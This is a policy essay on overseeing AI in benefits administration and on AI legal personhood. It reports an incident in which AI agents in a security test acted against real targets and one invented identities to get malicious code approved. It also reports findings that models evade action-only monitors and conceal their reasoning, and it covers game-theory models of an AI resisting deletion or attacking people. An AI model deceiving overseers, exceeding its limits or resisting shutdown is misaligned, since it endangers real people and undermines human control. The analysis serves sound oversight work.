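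People are not a safe alternative either. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites estimates that 44% of American food stamp denials are incorrect, and that between 20% and 40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system contain errors. A system that was wrong 2% of the time would be a great improvement on either, even with a mediocre reviewer. But Robodebt shows how much harm a single error can do when it affects everyone.

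Reviewers can catch more errors if they concentrate on the files most likely to contain them. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among the 100 files the system is least certain about. An official who spends 50 minutes on each of those files and catches 60% of their errors corrects 9, compared with 6 before, in half the total time. This works only if the system's uncertainty is a good guide to where its errors are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A government that buys the more accurate of two systems may therefore spend more overall, because more of the system's work needs review.

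An official who rarely catches an error may still be worth having. She might notice that refusals have suddenly tripled in one town, or decline to carry out an unlawful order. To do either, she needs time to think and some power to object. If she has two minutes per file and is judged on how many she finishes, her main role is to take the blame for mistakes.

### The pressure to let AI act

A reviewer who costs £25,000 per error caught is an obvious target for the next round of cuts. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, explains why such pressure is hard to resist. It responds to the proposal that AI should only give answers for people to check and act on.

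His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process only 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose a claim in a benefits office takes an hour of work, 10 minutes of which is review. Software that did the other 50 minutes instantly would make the work six times as fast, and after that the only way to speed it up would be to cut the review. The better the AI becomes, the more of the remaining cost and delay is due to people.

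Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment or look something up, while a tool that only answers questions has to work with what it is given. He adds that an agent can always choose just to answer, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

This last step assumes that doing well means getting the best result on the task. A state also needs accountability, which more accurate software does not provide. His point about learning is stronger, since an AI system that can request the missing doctor's letter will give better advice than one that can only read the file. But a government can let software gather information without letting it refuse a claim. Another objection is that much of a modern model's ability comes from predicting fixed collections of text, and that agents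 use this ability but did not produce it.

Events have mostly supported Branwen's view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from campaigners who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. But customers still use people to supervise them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

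The pressure to stop relying on human decisions is strongest in the armed forces. Branwen cites signs that American drone operators were already becoming rubber stamps, and expects rivalry with Russia and China to push the Pentagon towards full autonomy. A benefits office faces no such rivalry, so it can keep a slower human review if a minister is willing to pay for it and defend the longer waits.

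### Can a government rely on watching its AI?

A government that lets an AI agent act can have it monitored and step in when something goes wrong. The monitor is often another AI system, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and blocks anything suspicious or alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

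UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces the institute's May 2026 report, based on 25 interviews with experts, on how this kind of oversight might get worse. By December the institute had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. The institute does not think any other method can yet fully replace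 readable reasoning.

The models in those enclosure tests were following instructions, so the results show what models can do, not what they are inclined to do. The July incident, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to get malicious code approved, is evidence about inclination, because nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

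The conditions were unusual. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible within its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm. It admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

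For a government, the timing may be the most useful detail. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. A benefits office that could shut down its AI just as quickly could still send out thousands of wrong refusals if it took three days to notice the problem.

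The institute then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why the model behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

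These findings should change how a ministry supervises its agents. The ministry learns little about whether a model will take an action by asking it whether the action is acceptable. A monitor that accepts the model's stated reasons can be misled when those reasons are bad. A monitor that worked on one model may not work on the next, so the ministry should test it again at every upgrade and keep the right to refuse the upgrade if the monitor fails. Winter (2026) makes a related legal argument in *Suspicious Minds*, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

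### Defences that do not depend on constant attention

Random audits show how often the whole process goes wrong. An experienced official takes 300 closed claims at random and decides them afresh, without seeing the earlier recommendation or outcome. If she finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 correct files is only

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%.

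At an error rate of 2 in 1,000, however, she would find no errors in more than half of her audits, so very accurate systems need much larger audits. The files must be chosen at random because people who are overpaid seldom complain, and some who are underpaid give up.

An office can also test its reviewers by slipping in recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch, provided it removes these files before they affect anyone. This may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment that tested a similar idea by varying how often rare cases appeared among the examples used to give people feedback. It also warns that adding more reviewers may not help when errors are very rare, because the reviewers share a tendency to miss them.

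The same problem limits second opinions. If two reviewers each catch 30% of 20 errors independently, they let through

20 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 10,

compared with 14 for one reviewer. If they both overlook the same errors, the number stays at 14. The second reviewer therefore needs different information, such as a phone call to the claimant, and should not see the first one's conclusion. An AI reviewer is much cheaper, but it also has to be able to check the facts. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts about company accounts that another AI had written. When it could look up only one figure per draft, it caught about a third of the planted errors. A ministry that uses an AI reviewer should let it look up much more than that, and preferably choose a model from a different company.

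Acts that nobody can undo deserve slower procedures. A government can repay a wrongly withheld benefit with interest, but it cannot undo a missile strike or a deportation to a country where the person is then killed. For acts that cannot be undone, it could require a review of the original evidence by a second official and a waiting period in which the person affected can object. If the deadline passes without a decision, the government should not go ahead. Delaying benefits can itself do harm, so an office should usually keep paying someone who already receives them until an official has heard the objection.

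Limits on what a system can access work even when nobody is watching it. After the July incident, the UK institute decided that its staff must justify any internet access for an agent instead of granting it by default, and began to introduce live monitoring that can block an action. A benefits office can go further and limit how many actions an agent takes. If an agent can issue at most 50 refusals a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for three days can produce at most 150 wrong ones, few enough for staff to telephone every claimant. With 100,000 claims waiting, such a limit would soon cause delays, so the office could apply it only to refusals and raise it each time a sufficiently large audit finds few errors.

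## What would it mean to make an AI a legal person?

Permissions, audits and daily limits all treat an AI system as equipment. If the benefits office's software wrongly refuses the man with the bad back, he takes the office to court, and the software is not a party to the case. Under the personhood option, he might sue the AI system or a company that it runs. That would help him only if the court could order the defendant to appear and the defendant had its own money to pay him. Being able to be sued and being able to own money are legally separate, and a legislature could grant one without the other.

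### Natural and juristic persons

Nearly all legal systems recognise both natural persons, who are human beings, and juristic persons, such as companies. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea of a juristic person to Pope Innocent IV. In about 1250 he described the monastery as a *persona ficta*, an artificial person that could hold certain rights although it had no soul.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, explain that the law creates juristic persons, such as companies, but only recognises natural persons, such as human beings. A parliament can create a company with one statute and abolish it with another. A human being exists before anyone registers the birth, and a parliament that struck that person off the register would be wronging someone who still existed. Some countries have made rivers legal persons, but Alexander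 and colleagues argue that the person in such cases is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river.

The law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has dealt with the question, according to Alexander and colleagues. If a state made an AI system a juristic person, it could later withdraw that status, much as it can dissolve a company. If it recognised the system as something like a natural person, switching it off might count as killing. The kind of personhood a proposal would grant therefore matters to anyone who cares about human control.

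### The bundle

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki thinks the usual definition of a legal person, anything with at least one legal right or duty, is too loose. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki, 2019), he imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids cruelty to household robots. If the robots can suffer, the act arguably gives them a right. But their owners can still sell them, so they are like dogs, which the law protects from cruelty without treating them as persons.

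On Kurki's bundle theory, a legal person is something that holds enough of a large set of rights, duties and powers, which the law can grant separately. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor say in *AI as Legal Persons* that, in practice, such a view treats the full set that an adult holds as the standard case and other legal persons as variations on it.

| Part of the bundle | Young child | Company | What it would mean for an AI system |
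|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | It has money that its maker's creditors cannot take |
| Making contracts | Mostly through a guardian | Yes | Its promises bind the system instead of its user |
| Suing and being sued | Through a guardian | Yes | It is a party in court |
| Paying damages | Rarely | Yes | It pays from its own funds |
| Being punished | No | Yes, for example by a fine | A court can fine it or order its shutdown |
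| Protection from harm | Yes | Its property, but it has no body to protect | The law limits how people may treat or delete it |
| Voting | No | Almost never | It counts as a citizen |

Some of these are of little use alone. A duty to pay damages doesn't help the man with the bad back if the AI system cannot own anything. The state could set up a central fund to pay on the system's behalf, but Chesterman (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* that this would really be compulsory insurance, and calling the system a person would be a formality. A state can also grant a title that carries almost no rights or duties. In 2017, Saudi Arabia declared a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, which Novelli and colleagues regard as largely symbolic.

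Other parts of legal personhood are easy to separate. A company can own a bank but cannot marry, and a state that let an AI system own property would not have to let it vote. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) gives a strong reason not to, warning that because AI systems are easy to copy, one company could create very large numbers of digital voters. In a town with 10,000 human voters, 10,001 copies would be enough to win every election.

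Protection from harm differs from the other parts of legal personhood because its holder doesn't have to do anything. A baby has it from birth. Kurki thinks that an entity can be a purely passive legal person, as a baby is, only if it matters for its own sake. An AI system that did not matter in this way could still be an active legal person, one that performs duties and exercises powers. Its business partners would only need to be able to rely on it to keep its contracts, whether or not it understood a contract as they do.

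Kurki also asks how separate an AI system's money is from its owner's, and how independently the system can act. A bank's trading program is neither separate nor independent, since every trade it makes is the bank's. A teenager with savings is separate but not independent, because her father's creditors cannot take her money but he has some control over how she spends it. A state could put an AI system in the teenager's position, with a fund to pay people it harmed and a human supervisor who could cancel its contracts. This would leave humans with more control than full independence would, provided the supervisor had time to look at the contracts.

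### Useful to others, or owed something

A state might make an AI system a legal person because doing so would be useful to people, or because it owed the system that status. Chesterman calls these the instrumental and inherent grounds. Companies are legal persons on instrumental grounds. For example, people invest more readily in a railway if the company is liable for its debts and they are not, whether or not anyone thinks the company deserves legal status. Human beings are legal persons on inherent grounds, so a baby is a legal person regardless of whether it is useful to anyone.

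The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered both grounds in a 1992 essay, "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences", which Novelli and colleagues summarise. He first asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. It might do the technical work well, and it could buy insurance against its mistakes. But a trustee must also answer for negligence and use judgement when something happens that nobody foresaw when setting up the trust, and Solum doubted that an AI could do either.

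Solum then imagined an AI that demanded constitutional rights, such as free speech or protection from involuntary servitude. That claim depended on other qualities, including consciousness and moral worth. He did not try to settle whether an AI should be a legal person. He thought people would learn more from a practical question, such as who may manage a trust, than from arguing about whether machines can think.

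His worry about judgement has less force now than in 1992, because AI agents handle many situations that nobody planned for, though Mythos 5's conduct in the British security test might still make a trust's beneficiaries nervous. His worry about responsibility is as strong as ever, because insurance can compensate for harm, but accountability also requires an explanation and the possibility of a sanction.

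It is unclear what would work as a sanction. A fine influences a company because its managers have something to lose. Chesterman argued in 2020 that a fine would influence an AI system only if it were programmed to maximise economic gain. Kurki replies in effect that a system with a goal has a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't care about money or itself, because being disabled would stop it from reaching that goal. This is plausible for a system that pursues a stable goal over a long period, though such a system would have the same reason to hide what it had done. A government can already recall or switch off a faulty system without convicting it of anything. Legal personhood might make this slower if it gave the system a right to be heard first.

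In his 2026 chapter, Chesterman concludes that neither ground is yet strong enough. On the instrumental ground, the law can already deal with most of what AI systems do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, software can make a binding contract for the person who uses it. He would strengthen the existing rules by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring developers to show that they can pay for harm. On the inherent ground, he sees no evidence that any AI system experiences the world. Most legal systems could make AI systems persons, he writes, but none has to, and for now none should. He would reconsider if a future system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

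Chesterman's case against the instrumental arguments for AI legal personhood is strongest against proposals meant to fill gaps in liability. He does not fully answer another instrumental argument, that AI systems with their own property and contracts would have less reason to harm people.

The inherent ground depends heavily on consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system. Hoel and Aguirre argue that human-like rights also require a single subject that lasts over time, and that the swarm-like nature of today's leading AI systems makes such a subject harder to find. Suppose a benefits office runs 500 copies of a model every morning and closes them at noon. A law that protected "the AI" from harm would have to specify whether the copies were one person or 500, and whether closing them counted as killing anyone.

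### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament. Its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which Mady Delvaux steered through the legal affairs committee, led to a resolution in February 2017. In it, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of paying for damage caused by robots.

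Most of the options in the Parliament's resolution concerned how to pay for damage. Owners or manufacturers might have to buy insurance, as drivers do, and a compensation fund could cover damage that the insurance did not. Those who paid into the fund might have their liability limited, and a public register would link each robot to its fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated robots a legal status "in the long run", as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament also stated in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. It had asked for a study of a distant possibility, but much of the later debate treated that possibility as a plan.

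In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter to the European Commission calling the idea of making robots legal persons "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). Nathalie Nevejans wrote in *AI and Robotics* that she had drafted the letter "to fight against this drift". The signatories accused the European Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. By 8 June the letter had 257 signatories.

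According to RENFORCE Blog (2018), the signatories also argued that a legal status modelled on natural persons would give robots rights that conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights. This was probably their weaker argument, because the Parliament had proposed a duty to pay for damage, which a juristic person can have without any human rights. A better objection is that the other options would already provide compensation. If a care robot drops a patient, an insurer can compensate her whether or not the law calls the robot a person. The new status would add something only if the law could not hold any human being or company liable.

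The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought it could keep such cases rare. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), found no need for a new kind of legal person, as the law firm Pinsent Masons also reported. According to Novelli and colleagues' summary, the group advised that operators of high-risk systems should be liable even when they are not at fault, and should perhaps have to carry insurance. Operators should also bear more of the burden of proof when a system's logs are missing. This would help the man with the bad back, who could not otherwise prove what went on inside the software.

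The EU has since applied the same principle in its AI Act and its revised product liability law, which treat AI as a product for which people and companies are responsible. Novelli and colleagues expect little further movement towards AI personhood there in the next few years.

### A company with nobody in it

The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the United States may not need a new law, because its rules already let software control a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a legal person whose owners can arrange its management largely as they like. Kurki sets out the argument in detail.

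Bayern's argument starts from the idea that a contract can attach legal consequences to almost any event. Two people can agree that a debt falls due when the temperature drops below zero, or when a program prints a certain word. So the founder of an LLC can sign an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system decides, and then withdraw. Under a model statute, the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, an LLC can survive for up to 90 days without members, for example after its only owner dies. Bayern argues that this limit is a default rule that the operating agreement can override. If so, the company continues indefinitely with no human in it, and the AI system can use the company's powers to own property, sign contracts and sue.

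Chesterman calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured". The 90-day rule seems designed to give an ownerless company time to find a new owner, and a judge could reasonably refuse to let a founder use it to leave a company permanently without one. Opening a bank account could also be a practical obstacle, because a bank will usually want to know who controls the company first.

Setting aside the details of American law, Kurki thinks the AI system is not a legal person while the founder remains. He compares its position to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with. The slave could make contracts, but the master risked only the fund and could end the arrangement at any time. An AI system that runs a company for its sole owner is in much the same position. Once the founder has left for good, nobody can end the arrangement, and Kurki accepts that the AI system is then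 a legal person. He adds that allowing this would probably be a moral mistake if the AI did not matter for its own sake.

He also suggests why someone might do it. An unpopular property tycoon wants to raise the value of his land, but nobody in the district will deal with him. So he funds a company to promote business there and gives control of it to an AI system, keeping none for himself. His neighbours can now trade with the company knowing that their payments do not go to him. But if a programming error led the company to do something that harmed everyone, including the tycoon, neither he nor anyone else inside it would have the authority to correct it. A court might still be able to close the company down, but it would fail the test of human control because no identifiable person could direct or correct it from day to day.

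Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every company to have a human with the power to overrule its software. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control over AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that people be able to read the systems' decisions in court. The issue became practical in 2026, when Delaware proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent.

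### American states that forbid it

While Europe dropped the idea, some American states banned it. Idaho was the first, in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to Deseret News, the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about a national push to give rivers and animals legal status and so limit access to natural resources. Under the statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The ban does not affect companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022.

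North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. AI Frontiers reports that by September 2026 Tennessee had become the fourth state with a ban, and legislators in eight others had introduced similar bills. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, notes that many of them share nearly identical text and have met almost no organised opposition.

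The newer bills focus on AI and go further. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying. Ohio's would declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, has said AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

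For now the bans change little, because AI systems were not legal persons before them. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting personhood, which judges were unlikely to do anyway. Novelli and colleagues cite Nadia Banteka's study of American cases, which found that when courts recognised an artificial person, the condition they relied on most often was that a statute provided for it.

How much the Idaho law forbids depends on what "personhood" means. If having one right is enough to make something a person, the state could not even pass Kurki's Robot Welfare Act. Under the bundle theory it could, because the robots would still be property. The law also seems to allow Bayern's company, in which the legal person is the LLC and the AI system only controls it. AI Frontiers points out that the existing bans do not settle whether something that is not a person may run a company. Some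 newer bills would partly close this gap by barring AI systems from holding corporate office.

This gap matters because many legislators want to prevent companies from blaming their software for harm. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill spoke of companies shifting "accidents onto the AI". But a business that wants to avoid paying can instead put the AI in a subsidiary that owns very little, which a ban on AI personhood does not prevent.

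A proposal in Kentucky addresses the problem more directly. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, was introducing a bill in September to confirm that AI cannot be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. The rule against using AI as a shield could help even if no court ever considered making an AI a person, because it concerns people who might use an AI to avoid criminal liability.

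### Are the bans premature?

Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, thinks that they are. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but objects that the laws make no provision for this changing. None of the laws or bills he examined expires, requires a scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

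Rost also fears that the AI laws could discourage research. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control to use its funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but he writes that funding for it fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as he partly admits, because the AI laws do not restrict research funding.

Rost goes too far when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal a statute. One that came to favour AI personhood would have to write new rules anyway, since judges could hardly design them all themselves. There is also a good democratic argument for leaving such a large decision to elected legislators. His criticism is much stronger against bills like Ohio's, because a legislature can decide whom the law treats as a person but cannot make an AI system unconscious by passing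 a bill.

His remedies would be easy to adopt. A ban could lapse after ten years unless the legislature renewed it, or be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Britain has a standing committee that advises on animal sentience as the evidence develops. A state worried about both rogue companies and its own ignorance could keep the ban on personhood but give it an expiry date, leave consciousness out of the statute, and make a human responsible for every company that an AI system runs.

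## Would giving AI systems rights make people safer?

Chesterman largely left unanswered the argument that AI systems with their own money and contracts would have less reason to harm people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the fullest case for this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, set aside whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything, and ask only how a system that pursues goals would behave under different laws.

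Salib and Goldstein have in mind a system that is roughly as capable as a person, has goals somewhat different from its owner's, and can predict how people will respond to its actions. It is also moderately powerful, so people cannot be sure of controlling it, but it is not powerful enough to be sure of defeating them. They consider today's systems too weak to qualify because an owner can switch them off instantly. The British security test in July, soon after they published, makes that look less certain.

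### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it at will. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. Once replaced, the old system could achieve none of its remaining goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to treat everyone else as an opponent, since the police, the courts and perhaps the army would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein call this the "state of nature", the term political philosophers such as Hobbes used for life without government.

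They model it as a game between two players, people and AI. Each can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other side permanently so that it cannot strike back.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking too earns 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side holds off, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

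The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that striking first is a big advantage and that the winner can make good use of what the loser had. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking an opponent it expected not to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that a different game might fit the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model therefore shows what rights might do if relations between people and AI were this bad, but it is not evidence that relations will be this bad.

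Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI system already expects people to delete it. A law against deleting AI systems seems more promising. People could still make the system work for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people would then get a payoff of 3,500 and the AI system 1,500. The system would obey, because it would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would keep using it, because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

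However, this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack wins 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division keeps the peace. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and then it would attack them. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything this law gives the AI comes at people's expense. People would be tempted to repeal the law, especially if they thought the AI was getting stronger.

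### Trade instead of war

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, an honest exchange earns each side 3. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both expect to be cheated, neither delivers and each gets 1. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation, cheating earns only 2, so both sides deliver.

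A contract never to attack would be worthless, because the victim of a successful attack would have no court to go to. But courts can enforce small contracts, and both sides can trade again after each one. If each round of trade earns 3, then 1,667 rounds earn 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. The AI would also need the right to own property, or its owner could take its earnings, and the right to sue people who damaged it, or they could force it to accept their terms by threatening to destroy it.

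Even with these rights, humans and AIs could still attack each other, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting than by trying to trade. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also help here by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

They cite some encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade makes war more expensive, and that isn't always enough to prevent it. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

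### The rights they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some of the rights that people have. They would withhold a right to self-improvement, because a system that suddenly became much more capable could upset the balance that makes trade worthwhile. They would also withhold a general right to privacy, since wars often start when each side misjudges the other's strength. And they would not let AI systems reproduce freely, because software is so easy to copy that AI systems could soon outnumber people.

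They leave open whether AI systems should have rights to vote and to political speech. Foreign companies and resident non-citizens often have secure property without a vote, so an AI system might not need a vote to trade. Their proposal would also attach duties to the rights. A system that used its wealth to become better at harming people could lose the law's protection for its contracts and property.

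These limits would be hard to enforce. An AI system with money could pay a laboratory to research better AI, and the laboratory's next model might be an improved copy of that system. A regulator would have to track what AI systems buy as well as what they do.

### When is trade worth more than an attack?

Salib and Goldstein's 1,667 rounds leave out discounting, which means counting a later gain as worth less than the same gain now. They write that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only of a very patient trader. If each round is worth 0.9 of the one before, trade at 3 a round is worth

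3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30,

however long it lasts. For the total to pass 5,000, each round would have to keep more than 99.94% of the value of the one before. An AI system that traded every day could manage that while discounting the future by about 20% a year. One that traded once a year would need almost perfect patience.

A simple model, with invented figures, illustrates how much depends on power. An AI system can trade, which is worth 30, or spend 5 on an attack that wins 100 with probability *p*. The attack is worth

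100 × *p* − 5.

Without rights, the system cannot trade and gets nothing by staying peaceful.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Value of attacking | Best choice without rights | Best choice with rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −2 | Stay peaceful | Trade |
| 20% | 15 | Attack | Trade |
| 50% | 45 | Attack | Attack |

Rights prevent an AI system from attacking only when the attack has between a 5% and 35% chance of success. Below that range the system wouldn't attack anyway, and above it trade is worth too little to deter an attack. At 50%, trade would have to be worth more than 4.5 a round to do so. Salib and Goldstein likewise expect rights to matter for moderately powerful systems but make little difference for very weak or very strong ones.

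A government can therefore reduce the danger by making an attack less likely to succeed, whether or not it grants AI systems rights. It could keep weapons off the networks that AI traders use and keep enough staff to run essential services without AI. This is a reason to combine the personhood option with the separation option.

Rights could also raise *p*, the chance that an attack by the system would succeed. If a system spent its profits on computer chips until *p* rose from 20% to 40%, an attack would be worth 35, so the system would trade peacefully for years and then attack. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first, while they were still stronger.

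Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if having them made a moderately powerful AI system overwhelmingly powerful. They think rights would more often prevent a war, but this judgement depends on their model, in which war is almost certain without rights. If the chance of war without rights were only 5%, giving AI systems property could endanger a peace that would probably have lasted.

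### Will people still have anything to sell?

Trade also requires people to have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could, based on the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers, because its time was worth more on other work.

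Whether giving an AI system rights would make people safer depends on what the system lacks. If it lacks chips, human workers are useful to it, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacks electricity, people compete with it for energy they need to survive, and it might do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein admit this. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. An AI system could gain by hiring a technician for a dollar a day, but she couldn't live on that.

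### Many owners or one bloc?

AI rights might also protect people from their own government. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth spread among many owners can check political power. If thousands of AI-run businesses owned their own money and could choose their customers, no government could direct them all as it directs its own software. A ministry that wanted an unlawful surveillance system would have to find a supplier willing to build it. A business that refused could live on its savings and challenge any punishment in court, much as Anthropic did. Such businesses could make it harder for a dominant state to leave the narrow corridor and become despotic.

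This works only if the businesses make independent decisions. Suppose there are 900 AI-run firms, with 300 running on each of three models. If copies of a model respond in the same way, the 900 legal owners act as three, and anyone who can retrain one model controls a third of the firms. A government could gain that control by pressuring one developer. The copies could also act together against people. One small firm would have almost no chance of winning the attack modelled above, but 300 firms acting together might have a good chance.

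Salib and Goldstein treat AI as one player in their model because, they argue, copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. This argument makes it hard to combine their model with the hope that many AI owners would check one another.

A state that wanted AI owners to spread power would therefore have to count models as well as firms. Competition authorities often treat companies under common control as one business. They could do the same with firms that run on the same model, and limit their combined share of a market. Even counting models could overstate how independent the owners were, because different models may behave alike if their developers trained them on similar data.

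### The "rights monster"

Hoel and Aguirre reach the opposite conclusion from Salib and Goldstein. They think almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that leaves people powerless. Hoel's basic reason, in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), is that rights exist to free their holder from control. AI systems are also easier to sympathise with than companies, and they can argue for more rights themselves.

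An AI system in charge of a company could use the rights that companies already have, without being granted rights of its own. In the United States, these include spending money to influence elections. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which thousands of such companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files many court challenges at once, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

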